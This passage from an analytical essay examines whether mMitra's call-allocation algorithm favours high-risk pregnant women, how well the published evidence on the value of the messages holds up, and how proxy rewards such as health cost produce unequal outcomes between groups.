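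They charted the average number of calls in each risk group and observed that a large percentage of the women called had scores of 0 or 1. Their text does not give the percentage or compare it with the number of eligible women at each score. The paper gives the group sizes in a later experiment. Of the eligible women, 597 (28 percent) were at high risk, with scores of 2 or 3, and the other 1,530 (72 percent) had scores of 0 or 1.

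If every eligible woman had had the same chance of a call, about 51 of the 71 weekly calls would have gone to low-risk women. Equal priority, which is also criticized in the paper, would therefore give low-risk women a large share of the calls. They would get more than half even if the algorithm moderately favored high-risk women. Their share would fall below half only if a high-risk woman were more than two and a half times as likely to get a call as a low-risk woman.

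The finding is good evidence that most calls went to women whom ARMMAN considers less in need, and a health program could reasonably object to that. But it does not show that a high-risk woman was less likely to be called than a low-risk one.

Verma and colleagues, who developed SAHELI, had already studied a similar question and reached a more favorable answer. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion for mMitra, so the developers used education and income as signs of disadvantage. They compared the women who received calls from the deployed system with everyone enrolled. Women with no formal education were 5.5 percent of those called and 2.8 percent of those enrolled. Women with a monthly family income of 5,000 to 10,000 rupees were almost 40 percent of those called and about 30 percent of those enrolled. The developers concluded that SAHELI favored women with lower incomes and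 less education, as ARMMAN wanted.

These figures include the size of each group, so we can estimate rough calling rates from them. Women with no formal education were about twice as likely to get a call as other enrolled women. Women in the 5,000 to 10,000 rupee band were about one and a half times as likely to get one as women outside it. With a budget of 1,000 calls a week, chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large.

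| | Jain and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 2,127 eligible women in a 2021 deployment | Women enrolled under SAHELI |
| Trait | Risk score from education, income and phone ownership | Education and income, each separately |
| Measure | Number of calls at each score | Share of women called against share enrolled |
| Finding | Many calls to scores 0 and 1 | Extra calls to two disadvantaged groups |

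The two findings are compatible, because a system can favor high-risk women and still make most of its calls to low-risk women. Suppose that high-risk women are 28 percent of those eligible and are one and a half times as likely as the others to get a call. Low-risk women would still receive 63 percent of the calls.

The two papers also classify women differently. A woman with no schooling who owns her phone and has an income above ARMMAN's threshold has a risk score of only 1. A call to her counts as reaching a disadvantaged woman in Verma and colleagues' analysis, but as reaching a low-risk woman in Jain and colleagues'. Phone ownership could make the results differ further, since it is a third of the risk score and the SAHELI analysis leaves it out. A system might favor women with little schooling and still neglect women who share their husband's phone.

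There may also have been a real difference between the two systems. SAHELI used 20 clusters instead of the first field test's 40, its developers removed records distorted by network outages, and it learned from different data. Both systems used the same reward, but its effect on high-risk women depends on the predicted uplift, which could easily have differed.

The SAHELI analysis has its own weaknesses. Women with no formal education were called at twice the usual rate, but they are such a small group that more than 94 percent of the calls went to other women. The analysis also compares the women called with everyone enrolled, which mixes the effect of the algorithm's ranking with the effect of ARMMAN's eligibility rules. If better-off women listen more, the rule against calling frequent listeners removes more of them before the ranking begins. Poorer women would then receive more than their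 share of the calls even if the system chose at random from the women who remained. The rule that skips women who have heard nothing for six weeks could have the opposite effect. Without the same comparison among eligible women only, we cannot tell how much of the advantage came from the algorithm.

Later work has relied rather heavily on this analysis. Boehmer and colleagues write in their ethics statement that earlier research showed that the deployed policy "prioritizes the most vulnerable populations", and one of the two papers they cite is the SAHELI paper. But the SAHELI paper describes the version that used clusters, while the policy in their own study used decision-focused learning. The SAHELI paper also looked at education and income rather than the combined risk score.

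Singh, Tambe and Taneja (2024), in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a more systematic check. They compare the mix of women selected with the mix in the whole population using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match. A single number would make it easier to compare versions of the system, but it does not show which women were favored, so a list that favored poor women could score as badly as one that favored richer women.

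The reward does not appear to have changed since these analyses. In 2022, Verma and colleagues listed building a preference for particular social groups into the algorithm's objective as possible future work. Their 2026 chapter on the whole project, which covers the deployment from April 2022 to the summer of 2025 and more than 350,000 mothers, still gives the reward as $R(s)=s$. Any advantage that the ranking gave poorer women in 2022 therefore came from the predictions, and the developers later replaced the model that made those predictions. If a new model predicted that poorer women respond less to a call, nothing in the reward would keep them on the list.

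## Is a message heard worth more to a woman at higher risk?

Whether ARMMAN should favor these women in the reward depends on how much each woman benefits from hearing a message. If a week of listening helps every woman by the same amount, a planner who wants to maximize total benefit should weight all women equally, and the homogeneous binary reward is right. The claim that the reward is misspecified assumes that a high-risk woman gains more from listening, or that the same gain matters more when she receives it.

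Jain and colleagues assert this premise without measuring it. They support it only with the argument that low-risk women have other resources and with ARMMAN's view that women with scores of 2 and 3 have more to gain.

### Two reasons for a higher weight

A value weight mixes a factual judgment with a moral one. For a high-risk woman compared with a low-risk woman, we can write it as

$$w = \frac{g_H}{g_L} \times m$$

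where $g_H$ and $g_L$ are the health gains each woman gets from a week of listening, and $m$ is how much more a given health gain counts when it goes to the high-risk woman. A planner who cares only about total benefit sets $m$ to 1 and needs evidence that $g_H$ is larger. A planner who gives priority to people who are worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism, sets $m$ above 1 and can favor the high-risk woman even if both women gain the same.

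High risk makes a larger gain plausible, because there is more harm to prevent. Suppose the chance of a complication is 20 percent for a high-risk woman and 10 percent for a low-risk woman, and listening regularly prevents one complication in ten. Listening then prevents two complications per 100 high-risk women and one per 100 low-risk women, which would justify a weight of 2. But the high-risk women may be less able to act on the advice, perhaps because they can't afford the supplements or because a mother-in-law decides what the baby eats. If listening prevents only one in twenty of their complications, the gain is one per 100 in both groups and the weight falls to 1. So a risk score can predict complications very well and still be a poor guide to whom the messages help.

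### Did the calls change what mothers did?

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether service calls improve both listening and health behavior. Their study covered 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023. They randomly assigned half of each month's group to a program with service calls, and over eleven weeks the algorithm picked 4,495 of these women for calls. They also ran the algorithm on the other half and recorded the 4,495 women it would have picked, but no health worker phoned them.

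Later in 2024, interviewers phoned women on both lists who had given birth after the calls, without knowing who was on which list. They completed 1,554 interviews. Dasgupta and colleagues' paper and the 2026 chapter by Verma and colleagues highlight the same three results:

| Answer | Without a service call | With a service call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
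| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Both papers call all three statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

The birth weight result reflects a difference in how heavy mothers said their babies were, though the researchers treat it as a sign that mothers knew the weight. The question asked for the baby's weight and gave credit only for an answer of 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly remembered 2.3 kg scored zero. When an earlier question asked whether they knew the weight, 99 percent of the women in both groups said they did, with a p-value of 1.

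If service calls really made babies heavier, that would matter more than better recall, but the effect looks too large. *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier trial, compared women who got the recorded messages with women who got none. The odds of a baby weighing at least 2.5 kg were 1.33 times as high with the messages, and even that difference was not significant (p = 0.064). The figures in the table above give an odds ratio of about 1.56, which would mean that a single phone call encouraging women to listen did more for birth weight than the messages themselves.

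Chance could also explain much of the pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues give p-values for 22 of the survey's 23 questions. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05, with a 30 percent chance of two or more. The chance of at least one as low as 0.008 would be about 16 percent. The simplest correction for 22 comparisons divides the threshold by 22, to 0.0023, and none of the p-values is that low. These figures are rough, since a mother who takes iron is probably more likely to take calcium too.

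The p-values also exclude the women who registered in December, more than a third of the total. The researchers found no significant difference in that group. They suggest that these women listened more even without service calls, and that further listening taught them little because the messages repeat important advice. If so, a message is worth most to a woman who has heard few of them, whatever her risk. But it may also be that the effect simply did not repeat in the December group.

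The comparison may also be biased because the researchers interviewed only those women in the service-call group who had picked up the health worker's call, which 77 percent did. They could not filter the other group this way, because no health worker had called them. Women who answer calls from a health program may be more likely to keep taking their pills. The researchers matched women from the two groups by Whittle index, but the index is not designed to predict who answers the phone. The bias is probably modest, since every woman in the results answered the interviewer.

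Neither paper breaks the results down by risk score, schooling, income or phone ownership. Such a breakdown would have told us little because the sample was too small. The published standard errors imply about 950 interviews with women who registered in October and November. If 28 percent of them were at high risk, as in Jain and colleagues' records, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between high-risk and low-risk women in the effect on taking calcium only if that difference was at least about 18 percentage points. The overall effect was 6 points, and detecting a difference of that size between the groups would take eight or nine times as many interviews.

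### Whom did the messages help?

Trials of the messages test the premise more directly, because some of the women in them got no messages. Murthy and colleagues enrolled 2,016 pregnant women from slum areas in two districts of Mumbai. Of every four women enrolled, the first three got mMitra's messages and the fourth did not. The researchers call this design "pseudo-randomized" because women were assigned in a fixed order instead of by chance.

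Babies in the message group were more likely to have all their vaccinations, but the researchers found no significant difference in malnutrition at age one. A companion paper, *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020), compares 22 practices in the mothers' own care. Women who got the messages did better on four, including giving birth in a hospital, and worse on two, including rest during pregnancy. The researchers had hoped to measure anemia, but at most about a third of the women's health cards recorded the necessary blood test. They also dropped 229 women from the message group who said they had never received a message, so the groups they compared were not quite the ones they had assigned.

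Neither paper reports whether the messages helped poorer or less educated women more. The 2020 paper found no discernible association between women's background characteristics and how much they knew, but this concerns their level of knowledge, not what they gained from the messages. The 2019 paper splits its results only by time in the program. Women who had received messages for seven to nine months did better on five infant care practices than those who had received them for one to three months. This suggests that more messages do more good, though the women with the longest exposure had also enrolled earliest in pregnancy and may have differed in other ways.

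The larger trial of Kilkari, a similar service that India's health ministry took over in 2019, does report results by social group. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women in the state of Madhya Pradesh to receive up to 72 weekly messages or none. The messages had no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome. About 34 percent of women in the message group used reversible contraception after the birth, compared with 30 percent in the other group (p = 0.007).

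The differences were much larger in some disadvantaged groups. Among the poorest fifth of women, those who had heard at least half of the content on contraception were 15.8 percentage points more likely to use a reversible method than those who had not. Across all women the gap was 7.4 points. For full immunization at 12 months, the gap between listeners and others depended on schooling:

| Mother's schooling | Gap in full immunization |
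|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points |
| Primary | 9.9 points |
| Secondary or more | 1.4 points |

At face value, these figures support ARMMAN's premise and suggest large weights. The poorest women would get a weight of about 2 compared with the average woman, and women without schooling would get almost 11 compared with women who finished secondary school.

But these gaps compare women who listened with women who did not, and listening was not randomly assigned. During the trial, 44 percent of the women changed their SIM cards and stopped receiving the messages. Those who kept the same card tended to be richer, better educated and from more advantaged castes. So a very poor woman who kept her number for more than a year and answered the calls was unusual among very poor women. She may have had a more settled home or a more supportive husband, and she might have had her baby vaccinated without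 the messages.

The randomized comparison supports this suspicion. Across all women, 41.7 percent of children in the message group had all their vaccinations at 12 months, against 40.5 percent in the group without messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The gap between listeners and others was 4.2 points, more than three times as large. A fair test of the premise would compare the two randomized groups separately among women with no schooling and among women with secondary schooling. LeFevre and colleagues' breakdowns by social group do not make that comparison.

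In a second analysis of the trial, *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021) compared women in the message group who had heard at least half of all the content with those in the group who had not. They concluded that Kilkari seemed to narrow gaps between rich and poor more than gaps between levels of schooling, and that among the poorest women, the better educated appeared to benefit. They suggest that education helps women use the messages. This is hard to reconcile with the immunization figures, where women with no schooling had the largest gap. The two papers define listening differently, and neither comparison is randomized, so they do not settle whether schooling raises or lowers the value of a message.

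ARMMAN's risk score gives a woman a point for low income and another for little schooling, and both raise her priority. If Mohan and colleagues are right, low income might mean that she gains more from a message, while little schooling might mean that she gains less.

The value of a message also depends on its subject and on the family. LeFevre and colleagues found one of the larger gaps in contraceptive use, 9.9 points, among women who already had a son, a trait ARMMAN's score does not include. The breastfeeding messages failed partly because many families did not count water or herbal tonic as food, so they thought they could give these and still follow the advice to give only breast milk. Giving high-risk women a higher weight would gain nothing for advice that no group of women follows.

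### What the risk score measures

The premise also requires that ARMMAN's score identify the women at higher risk. Jain and colleagues' records included each woman's stage of pregnancy and her earlier children and miscarriages, but the score uses only education, income and phone ownership. A woman who has had two miscarriages scores 0 if she has a good income, a degree and her own phone, while a healthy woman with little schooling, a low income and the use of her husband's phone scores 3.

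Jain and colleagues report ARMMAN's finding that the score is correlated with health outcomes, but they do not name the outcomes, give the size of the correlation or cite a study. The claim is plausible, since poverty and poor health often go together. Mohan and colleagues found that better-off women in the Kilkari trial were more likely to use modern contraception and to feed their children a varied diet, but exclusive breastfeeding hardly differed by social position.

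Phone ownership is the least obvious of the three factors. Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues (2020) examined it in *Does having a mobile phone matter?*, using a national survey of 45,231 Indian women who had recently given birth. After adjusting for wealth, schooling and other traits, they found that urban women with a phone of their own to use were more likely to have a skilled attendant at the birth, receive care after it and use modern contraception, but less likely to see a doctor or nurse early in pregnancy. In rural areas, phone access was not associated with greater use of care. mMitra works mainly in and around cities such as Mumbai and Pune, so the urban results matter more here. They give some support to treating phone ownership as a marker of who gets care, but they don't show that it predicts complications.

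The same survey suggests that the three points partly count the same disadvantage. In cities, 26 percent of the poorest women had a phone they could use, compared with 82 percent of the richest, and the gap in phone access between women with no schooling and women with higher education was 61 percentage points. A woman who gets the income point will therefore often get the other two. The score may still rank women sensibly, but a score of 3 does not mean three times the risk of a score of 1, and the published evidence does not show how to convert either score into a value weight.

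When a phone is shared, the person who stayed on the line for 30 seconds may not have been the mother. In the mMitra trial, Murthy and colleagues checked the call logs for women who said they had received no messages. Nearly half of those calls had gone unanswered, and family members had taken the rest. In the Kilkari trial, husbands often listened when the woman had no phone of her own. A higher weight for women without phones therefore increases the reward where a recorded week of listening is the weakest evidence that the mother heard anything. Messages that husbands hear may still be useful, though. LeFevre and colleagues suggest that husbands' listening may explain part of the rise in contraceptive use, most of which came from condoms.

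### The neediest, or those who gain most?

Even with perfect data on risk and benefit, someone would still have to decide who should come first. Suppose one call is left for three women whose listening habits are equally persistent, and ARMMAN has agreed on a value weight for each.

| Risk score | Uplift | Value weight | Uplift × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
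| 3 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.24 |

A planner who puts the worst-off first calls the woman with a score of 3. The default policy calls the woman with a score of 0, because her listening will rise most. A planner who multiplies each woman's rise in listening by her value weight calls the woman with a score of 2.

Putting the worst-off first has practical advantages as well as a moral one. It does not depend on estimates of uplift, which were poor in mMitra's early stages, and it is easy to explain to health workers. But it ignores whether the call will work. In the table, a call to the woman with the highest score has less than a third as much effect on listening as a call to the woman with the lowest score. The woman with the highest score would need a weight above 5 to come first under the weighted rule. Fairness objectives that maximize the outcome of the worst-off person avoid part of this problem,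 because they count what the help achieves for that person.

People usually argue for helping those who gain most because it does the most good with a fixed budget. Sharma and Wilder's comparison of ranking by risk with ranking by benefit gives this argument some support, but they measured benefit in the outcomes the programs were meant to improve, while mMitra's index measures gains in listening. If each week of listening improves health twice as much for the woman with a score of 2, calling her does the most good, so even a planner with no special concern for the worst-off should call her. Planners can claim that the default policy maximizes benefit only if a week of listening is worth about the same to everyone.

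Multiplying uplift by a value weight is the most attractive of the three rules in principle, because it accounts for both need and responsiveness. But it relies on two uncertain numbers instead of one. The uplift can be estimated from data, though the data are noisy. For the weight, ARMMAN has only a score of unknown accuracy and trials that do not show how the benefit of a message varies with that score.

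### The case for equal weights

Because there is so little evidence for any particular weight, there is a reasonable case for keeping every weight at 1. The total reward is then a count of listeners, which is easy to understand and check. With unequal weights, the total could rise while fewer women listened, and a donor or health worker would need to know the weights to see why.

Equal weights also mean that ARMMAN doesn't have to declare that one mother's listening counts three times as much as another's. A woman might reasonably object to a lower priority because she finished school, especially if her pregnancy is going badly. But the algorithm ranks women whatever the weights are, and the default policy ranks a woman lower if she is unlikely to respond to a call. She might object to that as well.

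Favoring high-risk women can also reduce the number of women who listen, for a benefit that nobody has measured. Women who miss a service call lose less than they might, because health workers give no vital health information on these calls that is missing from the recorded messages, as Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*. This makes equal weights easier to accept, but it also reduces the harm to low-risk women if ARMMAN favors others.

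Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to weight all women equally. If the planner gives high-risk women a weight of 2 when the true value is 1, it may call a high-risk woman whose uplift is barely more than half that of the low-risk woman she displaces, and lose almost half the benefit of the call. If the planner uses 1 when the true value is 2, it may call a low-risk woman when a high-risk woman with almost the same uplift would have gained nearly twice as much, which also loses almost half the benefit. The worst losses are the same size in both cases, so a weight of 1 needs as much evidence as a weight of 2.

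Evidence can settle only the factual part of the weight. ARMMAN exists to serve disadvantaged women, and it can decide that the same improvement in health matters more when it goes to the most disadvantaged among them. That judgment would justify some extra weight even if every woman gained equally from the messages, but it would not determine how much. It also differs from the claim in Jain and colleagues' paper that high-risk women have more to gain.

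## Why do proxy rewards produce unequal outcomes between groups?

A program that ranks people by a proxy and helps those above a cut-off treats two groups alike only if the proxy tracks need in the same way in both. If people in one group have lower proxy values than equally needy people in the other, they must be needier to qualify. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the program has no record of who belongs to which group.

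### One cut-off, two standards of need

Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, A and B, with equal needs. It wants to help the patients with the greatest need, but it ranks them by the cost of their care because it has records of cost. Each unit of need produces one unit of cost in group A but only three-quarters of a unit in group B, perhaps because patients in group B live further from a clinic and go less often.

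If the hospital sets the cut-off at a cost of 3, a patient in A qualifies with a need of 3. A patient in B has to have a need of 4, since $0.75 \times 4 = 3$. In general, if each unit of need in group $g$ produces $k_g$ units of cost and the cut-off is $c$, a patient qualifies when

$$\text{need} \ge \frac{c}{k_g}$$

If each group has 100 patients at each level of need from 1 to 5, the hospital helps 300 patients from A and 200 from B. Patients with a need of 3 get help only if they are in A.

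The relative gap can grow as help becomes scarcer. Suppose patients' needs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so most have small needs and a few have large ones. A cut-off at a cost of 1 then admits 37 percent of A and 26 percent of B, so a patient in B is about 72 percent as likely to be admitted as a patient in A. A cut-off at 3 admits 5.0 percent of A and 1.8 percent of B, which lowers that relative likelihood to 37 percent.

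Even perfect predictions of cost would produce these results, so an analyst who checks only whether the hospital predicts costs accurately will not find the problem.

Poor records are one cause of unequal outcomes between groups. Gaps can also arise when a program counts an outcome accurately but gives every unit the same value, or when it counts people who cross a threshold and ignores progress on either side of it.

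### Health cost as a stand-in for medical need

The best-known case closely resembles the hospital example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

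Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

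At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Yet care for the two groups cost about the same. At the median score, it cost $5,147 in the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

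The algorithm was therefore predicting costs fairly well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap.

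To measure how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 46.5 percent figure is more useful as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what a new algorithm would achieve.

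A separate experiment shows more realistically what changing the target can do. The researchers used the same methods and data, again without race, to build three models that each predicted a different outcome. The table shows the share of all costs and active chronic conditions that belonged to patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
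|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black. As expected, the model found more sick patients and fewer expensive ones. Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent there would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

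The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Checking only who was selected would not have revealed any of this. The algorithm under-selected Black patients even though it appeared to favor them. They accounted for 11.9 percent of the records and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off, but their needs exceeded the average by even more. Similarly, the extra calls that SAHELI gave women with no formal education may or may not have matched those women's extra need.

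The corrected target, a count of chronic conditions, includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may miss more illness in people who see doctors less often. It also measures need rather than how much a patient would gain from the program.

### Label bias in other programs

In machine learning, a *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Label bias* occurs when the label differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Random errors matter less because they don't consistently favor one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives arrests as another example. Police tend to make more arrests in poorer neighborhoods, so arrest records overstate crime among Black Americans relative to other groups.

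*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British case that involves a burden rather than a benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect welfare fraud. Because fraud depends on intent, which is hard to observe, the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy and so counted honest mistakes as fraud. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with claimants' age and disability, among other traits. If one group makes more honest mistakes on the forms, using the same cut-off for everyone exposes that group's honest members to more suspicion.

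A program's own decisions can also distort the label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that enrolling a patient in a treatment program may raise medical costs while improving the patient's health. A model that learns from those costs could then mistake the extra care for extra need. This was probably a small problem in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, since only 1.3 percent of the records came from enrolled patients. It could matter more in a program that treats a large share of the people it scores.

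### An accurate count that values every unit equally

It may be a mistake for mMitra's reward to give every week of listening the same value. Apart from shared phones, there is little reason to think that the call records undercount listening by high-risk women.

The arithmetic is still the same as in the hospital example. Suppose a week of listening does twice as much good for a high-risk woman as for a low-risk woman, the habit lasts equally long in both groups, and there are only enough calls for women with an uplift of at least 0.20. A low-risk woman then qualifies if a call would produce at least 0.20 units of benefit, while a high-risk woman qualifies only if it would produce at least 0.40. The program will pass over a high-risk woman who would gain 0.30 units and call a low-risk woman who would gain 0.25.

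More accurate records of listening would not change this. In the hospital case, the researchers had a better measure of need. ARMMAN has no comparable record of how much each woman gains from a message, so the size of this fault in mMitra is unknown.

An accurate count can also produce unequal results because some people cost more to help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) simulates a program that pays for rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings and risk arrest. In Boston, Black residents tend to live further from the main courthouse than White residents, so their rides cost more. The simulated city has the same pattern, with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents who have court dates, and the program has a budget of $10,000.

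The plan that produced the most court appearances added 730 of them and gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. A plan that gave them half of the rides added 710, which is 20 fewer appearances, a drop of less than 3 percent. A city would have to decide for itself whether to accept that loss, and the loss would differ in a city with different distances. But the simulation shows that an allocation can be unequal even when the program counts the right outcome and an appearance is worth the same to everyone.

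### Progress that a threshold hides

Pass-or-fail targets also create inequality. Suppose a school earns credit for each pupil who scores at least 50 on a test, and it has enough spare teaching hours to raise either one pupil from 45 to 52 or another from 20 to 35. The second pupil would learn more, but only the first would earn the school credit.

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied the law's introduction in Chicago's public schools and a similar reform the district made in 1996. After each reform, reading and math scores rose noticeably among middle-scoring pupils. The lowest-achieving pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the highest-achieving pupils was mixed.

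Teachers concentrating on pupils near the passing score would produce this pattern. The study compared pupils before and after the reforms, so other changes in the schools might have contributed. But the same pattern appeared after two reforms several years apart, which makes coincidence less likely.

A threshold disadvantages any group with more members far below it, even if the tests are unbiased and every score is accurate. It can also leave no reason to help people far above it, though that is usually less worrying.

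mMitra's 30-second rule has the same feature. If a service call persuades a woman who used to hang up at once to listen for 25 seconds, the reward does not change. Looking ahead to future weeks does not solve the problem, because the model has only two states and records no progress between them. A teacher can at least see that a pupil has moved from 20 to 35 and might pass next year. The published analyses do not say whether high-risk women are more likely to be far below the 30-second mark, so we don't know whether the rule works against them.

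A reward based on seconds heard would count partial progress, just as a school target based on points gained would. But it would still count every woman's seconds equally.

### Why removing race or income is not enough

Removing sensitive information from a model may not prevent unequal outcomes. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no information about race. The disparity arose from the choice of cost as the target, because the other inputs allowed the algorithm to predict who would spend less. Adding race would probably have changed little, since costs at a given score were almost the same in both groups.

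Even when a model is trained to predict the right outcome, removing information about race and ethnicity can make its predictions worse for the people the removal was meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a national health survey and applied a rule that screens anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. As a result, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit them, while about 9 percent of White patients would get one whose expected costs exceeded its benefits. A model that included race and ethnicity avoided these systematic errors.

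The developers of mMitra could remove schooling and income from the predictions, but a woman's week of listening would still earn one point regardless of her risk. The change might even hurt poorer women, since any advantage they had in SAHELI's ranking came from those predictions.

However, removing information can help when a model predicts a biased label. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) challenge the common advice to give a model every available predictor. More predictors generally improve forecasts of the proxy but can worsen forecasts of the true outcome.

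In the hospital example, suppose groups A and B are the same size and a model's only input is each patient's need. The model will predict the two groups' average cost, 0.875 per unit of need, for everyone, so it will rank patients correctly by need. If the hospital adds last year's costs as an input, the model can identify patients who tend to cost less than their need suggests and give them lower scores, which improves its cost predictions but makes its ranking by need worse.

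Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $X$ the predictors already in the model and $Z$ the one under consideration. Let $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ be the best prediction of the *proxy* from both. Leaving out $Z$ predicts the true outcome at least as well, measured by average squared error, if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X) \le 0$$

This means that among people with the same $X$, those the larger model scores higher do not tend to have higher true outcomes. In simple linear cases, the condition holds if, after accounting for $X$, $Z$ is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse.

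The paper's main example is arrest. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

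The researchers also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. They compared a model that predicted future costs from 150 predictors with one that used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information such as race, sex and age. At every program size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

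This is useful for a program that has only a proxy to learn from, but it doesn't justify deleting predictors in general. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information usually helps. Checking the condition also requires knowing something about how the predictor relates to the true outcome, which the program doesn't know. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or testing a range of plausible assumptions.

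Coston proposes a test for whether a model is predicting something it should not. It compares the model's errors on outcomes that the designers accept as targets with its errors on one that they rule out, such as race. The model passes only if there is good evidence that it predicts every accepted outcome better than the ruled-out one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing does not prove that a model predicts the ruled-out outcome, because there may be too little data for it to pass.

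The health cost algorithm might well pass the test with race as the forbidden outcome. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' was at the 50th, so the score alone is a poor predictor of a patient's race. The test would be more useful with high cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the accepted one. Coston's method allows this, but someone must first suspect that cost is the problem.

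### When better optimization makes the harm worse

If a proxy is only roughly right, using a more capable algorithm may do harm, depending on how the proxy and the true goal are related.

Suppose ARMMAN has 100 calls to divide between equally large groups of low-risk and high-risk women. A call has an uplift of 0.30 for a low-risk woman and 0.20 for a high-risk woman, but a week of listening is worth twice as much for the high-risk woman.

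| How the program chooses | Extra women listening next week | Value, with high-risk listening counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | 35 |
| By uplift | 30 | 30 |
| By uplift × value weight | 20 | 40 |

Replacing the random list with a perfect ranking by uplift produces more listeners but less value. If listening by a high-risk woman were worth less than 1.5 times as much as listening by a low-risk woman, the perfect ranking would increase both. In practice, uplift varies within each group, so a better model would also add value by finding more responsive women among those at high risk. Better predictions reduce total value only when the value lost by moving calls between groups exceeds the value gained by choosing better within them.

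Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person wants more of each of $L$ features of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system cannot keep increasing some features without reducing others. It keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

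One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of these four quantities, but the squares of the quantities can add up to no more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system keeps shifting resources past this point because its own objective is still increasing. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

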